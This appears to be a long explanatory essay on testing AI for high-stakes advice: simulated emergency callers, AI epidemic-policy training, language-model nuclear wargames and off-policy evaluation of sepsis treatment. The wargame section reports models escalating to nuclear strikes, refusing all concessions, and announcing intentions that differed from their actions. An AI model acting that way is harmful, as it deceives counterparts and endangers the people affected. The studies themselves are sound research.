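Studies of emergency call-takers have mostly measured opinions of the training. In *Sim911*, Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) built a simulated caller from recordings of real emergency calls and introduced it into training in Nashville, Tennessee. Nine of ten staff members rated it at least as good as training led by people. Only two of the ten were trainees, and six were training officers. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone handled calls better afterwards.

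Tests of two similar simulators also do not show whether practice improves conduct with real people. Al Owayyed and colleagues measured how believable and engaging people found the simulated child, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their simulated victim in dispatcher training.

Simulated callers clearly save experienced staff time. In Nashville, a class of 12 trainees typically practises 60 calls each, averaging 3.5 minutes. Each call needs two experienced people besides the trainee, so the class takes 12 × 60 × 3.5 × 2 = 5,040 minutes, or 84 hours, of their time. A simulator can also play rare calls that staff seldom act out.

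More practice calls create more work for whoever gives feedback. *PACE* (2026), a study of training at an American emergency call centre, reports that reviewing and discussing one practice call takes 11.58 minutes on average. If 12 trainees each complete 36 calls in a day, their trainer would need more than 83 hours to review them all. If the counsellors' results apply here, unlimited practice without that review could make trainees worse at whatever the simulated callers fail to detect.

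Developers have therefore started to automate the feedback as well. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a system in regular use that plays callers over ordinary telephone equipment, then lists the required steps the trainee completed or missed. Quality assurance staff check its assessments against the recordings before passing them on. *LogiDebrief* (2025) tested another automated reviewer by asking 27 people, mostly trainees, to compare its feedback with human feedback without being told which was which. They rated the automated feedback 83% higher for completeness and 52% higher for clarity. Trainees can judge clarity but are poorly placed to judge whether feedback is right. Louie and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI feedback raised learners' confidence without improving their skills.

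### From the exercise to the field

A stronger test has people practise with a simulation and then face a person without help. Omar Shaikh and colleagues did this in 2024 with Rehearsal, a system for practising arguments such as office disputes. It let users try different replies to the same remark and gave feedback based on a theory of conflict. Afterwards, 40 participants had a dispute with someone working for the researchers. Compared with those who had only studied the same theory, those who had practised used 67% fewer escalating tactics and twice as many cooperative ones.

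This is direct evidence that practice with a language model can change how people treat another human being, but the researchers counted uses of the tactics that the system taught, and the other person was acting. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2006 that Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents listened more actively after a two-week crisis negotiation course, but they also measured this in role-plays. Those role-plays were with people, and the course included much more than practice conversations.

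Results in the field are rarer, but researchers can measure them when the work is common enough. In 2022, Robin Engel and colleagues reported on de-escalation training in the police department of Louisville, Kentucky, where groups of officers received the training at different times, in random order. Afterwards, incidents in which police used force fell by about 28%, injuries to civilians by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The study shows that training for tense encounters can reduce harm in the field, but not how much the acted scenarios contributed, because officers also had lessons. The training did not use language models.

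Emergency call centres could run a similar trial of simulated callers, because they record their calls and each new call-taker soon handles many. If beginners miss a required question in 20% of live calls and practice with a simulator reduces this to 15%, the trial would need about 906 calls per group, by the formula used earlier for barricades. A busy centre could collect these within weeks. But calls handled by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the trial would also need dozens of trainees, from several classes of 12.

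## Can simulation test advice to governments?

A call centre can test a training method on hundreds of live calls, but a health ministry facing a new infection cannot rerun the epidemic to test one. An AI system that will advise the minister on schools and trains therefore has to practise on a simulated population.

### Practising on a simulated population

The simplest simulators, called compartment models, sort people by their stage of infection. In the SEIRD version, everyone is susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, recovered or dead, and some people move from one group to the next each day. The number of new infections per day is

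new infections = β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of infectious people and N is the population. β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. If β is 0.4 and almost everyone is susceptible, 1,000 infectious people infect about 400 others a day. Closing schools lowers β, vaccination takes people out of S, and testing shortens the time that infectious people spend among others. More detailed simulators give each simulated person a household, a job and a daily journey.

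A trainer can restart such an epidemic as often as she likes and let the policy choose new measures each simulated week.

In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained an AI policy to recommend COVID-19 restrictions. Its inputs were seven figures, including deaths and the growth in cases, and it chose among three levels of lockdown and three levels of travel restriction. The reward gave a fall in infections twice the weight of a fall in deaths or a rise in recoveries. The researchers first trained the policy on data from 186 countries, holding back a fifth of the data for testing, and then trained it in a SEIRD simulator, which could produce outbreaks unlike any in the records.

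To compare the first version with real governments, Abdollahi and colleagues took starting points from the held-back data and ran two simulations from each, one using the measures the government had actually taken and the other using the policy's choices. After 100 weeks, the policy had a cumulative reward of about 12.5% of the population, compared with 9.5% for the governments. The researchers' own model generated the consequences in both simulations, so the result doesn't show that any country would have had fewer infections under the policy, and they limit their claim to the simplified model.

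The policy's choices give further reason for caution. It suspended flights 98% of the time, usually along with limits on gatherings, and never chose the strictest lockdown. The reward ignored the cost of closures, so it gave the policy no reason to prefer mild measures to strict ones. The policy may have avoided strict lockdowns because governments imposed them when infections were already climbing, which makes lockdowns look harmful in the records. Governments had also used the policy's most frequent combination only about 7% of the time, so the data contained relatively little evidence about its effects.

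The reward for recoveries is odd too, because nobody can recover without falling ill first. If the infection term counts people who are currently ill, the policy loses one point when someone falls ill, regains it when they recover, and gets another half point for the recovery. A large outbreak with few deaths could then score higher than a small one.

### When people react to the rule

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to people's past behaviour can fail when a government uses it to choose a new policy. The old rules partly shaped that behaviour, so it may change under new ones. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

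Suppose that 10,000 people a day leave the two infected cities by train and that one in a thousand is infected. Ten infected travellers then leave each day, or 140 over two weeks. The ministry considers announcing that the trains will stop in three days. A model fitted to normal travel predicts that only 3 × 10 = 30 infected people will leave before then. But when families hear the news, six times as many people travel on each of the three days, so 3 × 60 = 180 infected people leave. The announcement spreads the infection further than two weeks of doing nothing would have, although the model fitted every day of the old data.

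People reacted this way in Italy in March 2020, when a draft decree closing off Lombardy leaked to the press and travellers hurried to catch trains out of Milan. A ministry can avoid the rush by stopping the trains without notice. But people in the next city along the line will have seen this and may leave at the first rumour.

People also change their behaviour without being ordered to. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses on either side of boundaries between areas with different rules in the spring of 2020. Customer visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. A simulator that attributed the whole drop to closures would greatly exaggerate the effects of both another closure and reopening.

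Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the rules change, such as people's aims and the limits on what they can do, and to work out their behaviour from that. In the train example, each simulated family would weigh the trouble of leaving against the risk of being stuck. This is better than assuming that travel stays constant, but the modeller still has to find out how much families care about each, and the old travel data contain little information about this.

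The critique affects some parts of an epidemic model more than others. The time between infection and symptoms is the same whatever the government announces, so a simulator can predict fairly reliably how soon a measure will show up in the figures. It is least reliable about closures and travel bans, which work only by changing behaviour. Training makes the problem worse because it searches for measures that look better than anything governments have tried, and nobody has seen how the public reacts to those.

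### Simulated nuclear crises

In a crisis between states, each side also tries to anticipate and mislead the other. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated similar teams. The two broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its choices. Those models are long out of date, but most later experiments don't compare models with people.

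Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play out whole crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

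Payne counts at least a limited nuclear strike in 95% of the games. This count includes two options ranked above a limited strike that are only threats, but he reports three such threats before any strike, so the overcount is probably small. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's choice more severe.

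Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its most severe actions rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities.

The rules and scenarios explain some of these results. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Models were told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that escalated and refused to concede was therefore partly following the text it was given. The scenarios with deadlines also included stories about an imminent first strike and the overthrow of the government, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadline can't be entirely separated from the effect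 of the story.

But the models also behaved differently in the same scenario. In the scenario about allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going further than warning that they were considering nuclear weapons. Chance may explain part of the difference between two single games, but the pattern suggests that the models had different tendencies.

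### How small changes alter the advice

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models were told to win a board game between two nations and chose the last move. Their side had nuclear weapons, and the other side could not retaliate. In a version where their side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese.

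To find out why, Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in. When told to reason in Japanese, the model launched 37% of the time. Telling it to reason in English, which it was already doing, raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Simple changes can also make a model more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model play eight nations over 14 simulated days and scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. When the model first had to write down ways to de-escalate, the average score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 and the model took no nuclear actions. Making the model's output less random, by setting its temperature close to zero, lowered the score to 3.33. Giving the model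 a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because it used only one model and ten runs per condition. It also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

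*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and named real countries as the state receiving advice. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines, but the models were also inconsistent, which is harder to justify. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

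GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Task | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | A strike in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | A limited strike or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | A limited strike or higher in every game |
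| Touchent | Make the last move against a state that can't retaliate | A launch in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and position |

The percentages measure different things, and a long game gives a model more chances to strike than a single question does. Even so, a government that read only one of these studies would badly misjudge how GPT-5.2 behaves in the other two settings.

### What a wargame can show

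These experiments are good evidence of how particular models respond to particular texts about a crisis. Using them to predict a real crisis also assumes that the models decide as leaders would. Evidence from people counts against this assumption for nuclear weapons. In 2018, Reid Pauly examined records of American wargames and found that the players, many of them senior officials or officers, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The players also knew that nobody would die, so imaginary stakes alone do not explain the models' readiness to strike. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people. He argues that simulated crises can be useful for studying strategy, but only if researchers first establish where models reason as people do.

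Specialists in wargaming have long warned against treating even games with human players as predictions. Peter Perla, in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), presented games as a way to explore how people make decisions, and stressed that no game can be duplicated because the players will choose differently next time. Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy and took part in such games, pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. A game is useful because an opponent can think of those things. On this view, a game produces hypotheses that somebody then has to check. For instance, if a simulated mayor shuts his city's station in defiance of the ministry, the ministry's lawyers can find out whether a real mayor has the legal power to do that.

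A fixed menu allows few surprises of that kind. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original menu had offered only yes or no.

Other researchers do treat wargames as experiments. Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2018 for digital games that large numbers of people could play, so that researchers could vary one feature of a crisis and compare the results. Language models make this easy to do on a large scale, as the 380,000 answers that Jensen and colleagues collected show. They also make it possible to rerun a game, which removes Perla's objection that nobody can.

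Rerunning the game a thousand times would average out chance and show accurately how much a deadline affects GPT-5.2, but it wouldn't show whether deadlines affect governments in the same way. To learn that, researchers would have to give experts and models the same crisis with and without a deadline, and see whether both changed in the same direction. Even that would be indirect evidence, because the experts, unlike heads of government, wouldn't be responsible for a country.

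For now, the exploratory view is stronger when the games are used to study real crises, and the experimental view is stronger when they are used to study the models themselves. Neither view supports training an adviser to win these games. A system trained on Payne's game would learn that escalation gains territory from a rule written into the game.

### Testing smaller tasks

Few studies have evaluated AI on foreign policy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records, almost all by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Five dealt with real-world foreign policy, including the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues. The other seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy as a substitute.

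The true number is probably higher. The 12 do not include Payne's study, which appeared two months before the end of the search period, or an earlier foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen's group that the survey cites. The survey also could not cover secret evaluations by governments. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 records that their screening would have excluded and found no relevant papers. But if those 500 were a random sample, up to 0.6% of the excluded records could still be relevant (with 95% confidence), which would be more than 400 papers, though still a tiny share of the total.

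Pozniak and Sania propose testing AI on small, well-defined tasks and leaving people to combine the results. A model might map what each party to a dispute wants, look for signs of escalation, list policy options, review the wording of a draft agreement or track whether the parties keep to it. Graders can check much of this work, for example by looking up a citation or seeing whether the model missed an obligation in the text. If a model makes many predictions, they can also check whether events it gave a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

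The health ministry could use the same approach. A model could collect passenger figures, list the minister's legal powers and mark which estimates depend on only forty cases. This would be useful, and someone could verify it by evening. But the advice could still be bad if every figure were right and every option legal, because the ministry might overlook that announcing the closure would fill the trains.

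### Disagreement about success

Smaller tasks also leave open what the advice should achieve. Suppose a forecast shows that closing schools for a month would prevent 200 deaths, and that a million pupils would each miss 20 days of school. That is 20 million school days, or 100,000 for each death prevented. Two ministers could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether to close the schools, and testing would not show which of them is right. Anyone who writes a reward function has to decide how to weigh school days against deaths, and the one that Abdollahi and colleagues used gave school days no value.

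The crisis experiments also measure success in conflicting ways. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game against the others. By Elbaum and Panter's measure, which counts only escalation, the same restraint would have scored best. Touchent's instructions made launching the surest way to win, but most readers will think the models that refused to launch were the better advisers.

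One response is to test whether a model obeys rules that people with different aims already accept. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts and counted attacks on civilian targets, which international humanitarian law forbids. All three models tested chose some such attacks. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. This kind of test can give a good reason to reject a model without settling what victory is worth. But it can't identify a good adviser, because a government can obey the laws of war while fighting a war it should never have started.

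Pozniak and Sania accept that defining success is partly political, and they want evaluations to reward systems that make trade-offs visible. Their own criteria are not neutral. For example, they would judge a list of options partly by whether it includes ones that avoid escalation, a criterion some governments would dispute.

A developer can keep more of the politics out of training by having the system forecast deaths, lost school days and costs separately and rewarding it only for accuracy. The minister then decides how to weigh them, and can change her mind during the epidemic without anyone retraining the system. Somebody still has to choose which consequences to forecast, and the minister's figures will omit any that nobody thought of, such as children going without school meals.

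## What can records of many past cases say about a different way of acting?

Records of past cases show how real people and real intruders reacted, whereas a simulated population reacts the way its programmers expect. But the records only cover reactions to what somebody actually did. A group of hospitals with files on a thousand ransomware attacks can count how often each response worked, but it would rather know how a different way of responding would have done in the same attacks. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed, without a simulator or an experiment on live cases.

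### Counting some cases more than others

Suppose all thousand attacks reached the same point, where one server was encrypting its files and there were signs of an intruder elsewhere. The night teams disconnected the wing in 250 attacks and contained 200 of those (80%). They watched in the other 750 and contained 450 of those (60%). Their overall success rate was 65%.

A new policy would disconnect the wing in 75% of such attacks instead of 25%. Disconnections are therefore three times too rare in the files, so the analyst counts each one three times. Watching is three times too common, so each of those attacks counts as a third:

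(200 × 3 + 450 × 1/3) / 1,000 = 75%

This is importance sampling. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general form:

V = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

N is the number of cases and Rₙ is the result of case n. For each decision in case n, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy, π_e, would take the recorded action a in situation s by the probability that the people who made the records, following π_b, would take it. The weight wₙ is the product of these ratios.

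Under conditions described below, the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off because a few cases with huge weights can dominate the sum. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the estimate's variance easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This gives steadier estimates but adds some bias, which shrinks as records accumulate.

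### Adding a prediction and correcting it

An analyst could instead fit a model that predicts the result of each action, and use it to estimate how well the new policy would do. Such predictions depend less on a few lucky cases. But if the model is wrong, the estimate will be too, and the analyst can seldom tell from the records by how much.

The doubly robust estimator uses both methods. For a single decision, it is

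V = V̂(s) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a))

The first term, V̂(s), is the model's prediction of how the new policy would do in situation s. The bracket is the model's error, the real result r minus the result R̂ that it predicted for the recorded action. The weight ρ is the same ratio of probabilities as before, so errors count for more on actions that the new policy is more likely to take.

Suppose the model predicts 60% success for watching, which is correct, and 70% for disconnecting, which is 10 points too low. Its prediction for the new policy is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 60% = 67.5%. The 250 disconnections went 10 points better than predicted on average, and each has a weight of 3, so the correction is 250 × 3 × 0.10 / 1,000, or 7.5 points. Adding this to 67.5% gives 75%, as before.

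For a series of decisions, Jiang and Li apply the correction at each one, working backwards from the last. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the estimate at step t is

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

Q̂ is the model's prediction of the total reward that follows the recorded action, and r_t + V_{t+1} is an estimate of that total based on the records.

The name means that, with enough data, the method gives the correct answer if either the prediction model or the estimated probabilities are correct. A good model also makes the corrections small, which reduces the variance. But Jiang and Li show that this removes only the noise that comes from which actions people happened to take. If the results depend heavily on luck, as they do at a barricade, the estimate can remain noisy even with a perfect model.

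### Three conditions

Both estimators can be calculated even when the conditions they depend on don't hold. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) sets out these conditions.

The first is overlap, which means that past decision-makers must sometimes have done what the new policy would do in the same situation. Hospitals differ over when to disconnect a wing, so their files probably include both choices. But almost every team unplugs a server that is encrypting files, so the records can't show what happens when a team deliberately leaves one running. Overlap is even harder to find in negotiation because no two negotiators say quite the same thing. An analyst has to sort sentences into types, such as "offers to fetch his mother". Broad types give more overlap but group together sentences that a frightened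 man would hear very differently.

The second condition is no hidden confounding, which means that the files must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Computer logs record what happened on each machine to the second, but they don't show that a technician pulled the cable because a nurse rang to say that screens were going dark. A negotiator responds to a man's breathing and tone of voice, which a transcript omits.

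An invented set of 1,000 barricades shows how much harm this can do. Negotiators hear whether the man's voice is softening, and they mostly put his mother on the phone when it is:

| Voice | With the mother | Everyone survived | Without her | Everyone survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | 400 | 384 (96%) | 100 | 98 (98%) |
| Not softening | 50 | 42 (84%) | 450 | 414 (92%) |
| All | 450 | 426 (94.7%) | 550 | 512 (93.1%) |

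Putting the mother on the phone makes the outcome worse in both kinds of case. Doing so every time would save everyone in 90% of barricades, while never doing so would save everyone in 95%. But if the files leave out the voice, an analyst sees only the bottom row, where calls with the mother did better, and would wrongly conclude that she helps. Even a million more files of the same kind would not correct this error, because they would leave out the voice too.

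The third condition is that one case does not affect another. Ransomware groups attack many hospitals and can change their methods after one hospital locks them out. Hospitals also warn each other, so the success of a late response may depend partly on an earlier victim's warning. Barricade incidents affect each other less, but a man who has seen on the news that police shot somebody during a surrender may not come out. If every police service adopted a policy that looks good in old records, people could also change the behaviour that the policy relies on.

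### How quickly matching cases run out

The more decisions a case involves, the fewer past cases overlap with a new policy. If the policy always picks one particular action in each situation, any recorded case that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose past responders took the policy's action 80% of the time at each of ten decisions. About 11% of cases (0.8¹⁰) would match throughout, so 1,000 files would provide about 107 usable ones. If responders took the policy's action only 10% of the time, one five-decision case in 100,000 would match, and a police service with twenty barricades a year would expect to wait 5,000 years for it.

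The effective sample size measures what unequal weights cost. The usual formula is

n_eff = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of cases if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if one case has nearly all the weight. In the hospital example, 250 attacks have a weight of 3 and 750 have a weight of 1/3, so n_eff is 1,000² / (250 × 9 + 750 × 1/9), or about 429. If each attack involved five decisions like this one, n_eff for the thousand files would be only about 14.

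The surviving cases may also be unusual. Barricades that match a new policy from beginning to end will often be short, because a short case has few chances to diverge from it.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what people already do and allow several reasonable actions, so that more cases have some weight in the estimate. Records can provide fairly good evidence about a small change to current practice, but a small change can usually bring only a small improvement. Records provide the least evidence about proposals that break with current practice, though these might help most.

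### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital files

Researchers have tried these methods most thoroughly on sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care decide every few hours how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Hospital computers store each patient's measurements and doses, and whether the patient lived.

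In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system that learned from such files. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, it analysed the records of 96,000 American patients using 48 variables, and its choice matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. No doctor had treated a patient on its advice, so the 98% figure was an estimate from records, with all the difficulties described above.

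Some months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two other makers of the AI Clinician, had shown how such estimates go wrong. They trained a similar system on 19,275 patients, letting it choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Of the 3,855 patients they set aside for testing, only 25 on average had received, at every step, the treatment that the learned policy recommended. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167. The 25 matching patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general.

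Under one weighted estimator, never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than any other policy. That estimate counted only patients who had received neither, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried.

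Predictions from a fitted model were no more reliable. One estimate of the learned policy's value was so high that it implied no deaths and stays of less than a day, even though 21% of the patients in the group died.

Some researchers had used a simpler test, plotting deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the system recommended. They found the fewest deaths where the two agreed. Gottesman and colleagues got much the same curve when they replaced the system's recommendations with random doses or with no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendation were mostly the sickest.

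These results come from a system built like the AI Clinician, so they don't prove that the AI Clinician gave bad advice. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned the AI Clinician itself after examining its recommendations for individual patients.

Its developers then moved to live wards. TrialX's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study in two British hospital trusts. The study first runs the software in "shadow mode", comparing its recommendations with doctors' decisions but hiding them from the doctors on duty. In a second stage, doctors see the recommendations. A follow-up, MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, includes questions to clinicians about whether a suggested dose seems too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. Shadow mode can reveal crashes and absurd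 recommendations, but not whether following the advice would help patients live longer, because nobody follows it.

### A larger study and the trial that could test it

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add it. They trained a model to make this decision and tested it, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They used 3,608 of these patients' records for training and the rest for testing, according to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by Europe's intensive care society.

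The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. Lesnick reports in a summary for JournalFeed that the model also recommended starting vasopressin when the patient's norepinephrine dose was lower, at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences.

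The question of when to give vasopressin suits off-policy evaluation better than the AI Clinician's question did, because it concerns one drug and the researchers checked the answer in several separate datasets. The overlap between the model's choices and the doctors' is still limited. If doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients and the model would give it to 87%, they disagree about at least 56% of patients, and they may also disagree about when to start it.

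The comparison also inherits the problem of the mother on the telephone. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data lacked important influences on survival, such as which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control. They cite the study's E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

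E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly √0.81 = 0.90, whose inverse is 1.11. This gives the E-value of 1.46 that Murray and colleagues cite. A hidden factor that made both agreement with the model and survival 46% more likely could account for the entire benefit. By the same formula, a factor that made both about 27% more likely would be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive. Good early care could plausibly have such an effect.

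Murray and colleagues also question the reward because the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so many small reductions could outweigh a death. They find the size of the benefit surprising too, since vasopressin and similar drugs lowered the risk of death by about 5% in pooled randomised trials, and the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect.

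Readers can easily overlook these reservations. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents an association as an effect. In the same article, however, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that directly tests the timing at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals switch every month between adding vasopressin early, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and late, at 0.4. The month determines which rule applies, regardless of how ill the patient is, so hidden confounding should largely disappear. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients,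 enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%.

Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and no results appear to have been published yet. Even a clear result in favour of starting early would support only the general direction of the model's advice, without testing that advice for particular patients. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, still calls the best timing uncertain.

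Sepsis is common enough for 13 hospitals to answer such a question within two years. Police services deal with far fewer barricade incidents and would struggle to justify assigning negotiating methods by the month, so they may have only the records to learn from.

### Replaying one case

Off-policy evaluation estimates an average, but after a bad night people usually want to know about that particular night. If the team watched and the intruder encrypted the whole wing, they would want to know whether disconnecting the wing would have helped.

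An analyst can use a structural causal model to estimate how a past case would have turned out under a different action. In the model, the result is a fixed function of the situation, the action and unknown factors that represent luck. The analyst works out which values of luck fit what happened, then changes the action and runs the model again with the same luck. A fresh simulation would draw new luck, so a lucky break might save the hospital whatever the team did.

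The difficulty is that the records don't determine how luck works. Give each attack a luck number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. Both of these models reproduce the success rates in the files, 60% for watching and 80% for disconnecting:

| Luck number | Watching | Disconnecting, model A | Disconnecting, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Contained | Contained | Not contained |
| 21–60 | Contained | Contained | Contained |
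| 61–80 | Not contained | Contained | Contained |
| 81–100 | Not contained | Not contained | Contained |

Watching failed on the bad night, so the luck number was between 61 and 100. Disconnecting would have contained half of the attacks with those numbers in model A, and all of them in model B. Model A assumes that disconnecting never makes things worse, whereas in model B it sometimes does, perhaps because some intruders start destroying files when they lose their connection. Even a perfect randomised trial could not show which model is right, because it too would measure only the 60% and the 80%.

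Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the problem gets worse with more than two possible results. Their example has four, which could stand for the state of the hospital an hour later:

| Result | If the team watches | If it disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole wing encrypted | 25% | 0% |
| One more server encrypted | 25% | 25% |
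| Several more servers encrypted | 30% | 25% |
| No further damage | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the team watched and lost one more server. In one model that fits these probabilities, disconnecting would certainly have led to the loss of several servers, while in another it would certainly have prevented further damage. The models differ only in the order in which they assign luck numbers to the results.

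The first answer seems perverse, since disconnecting makes it less likely that several servers are lost. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a rule that excludes it. A replay may switch from the observed result to another only if the new action multiplies the other result's probability by a larger factor than the observed result's. Here the replay may switch from losing one server, whose probability stayed the same, to "no further damage", whose probability rose by a factor of 2.5. It may not switch to the other two results, which became less likely.

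Their Gumbel-max model obeys this rule. It gives each possible result j a random number g_j, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the result with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j

where p_j is the result's probability under the chosen action. A replay keeps the random numbers that fit the real case and changes only the probabilities. With the figures in the table, the model gives a 77% chance that the hospital would still have lost one server and a 23% chance of no further damage. That seems more sensible than either certainty, but Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can distinguish their model from the others. The rule is an assumption about how luck works.

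They suggest using replays to decide which cases experts should review. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and trained a policy on records that left out diabetes and blood sugar. The average outcomes estimated by importance sampling and by the learned model were both better for this policy than for the simulated doctors, although the policy was actually much worse. The researchers then looked at the 10% of patients who had died but who, according to the replays, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, which a doctor could have noticed in the full chart. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) developed this review into a method that lets clinicians help redesign such studies.

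An inquiry into the hospital attack could use replays in the same way. If disconnecting saves the laboratory's files in a replay, an engineer can check whether those files were on a machine that disconnecting would have protected. A replay of the barricade may be just as plausible, but there is usually nothing to check it against.

### Bounds instead of a single number

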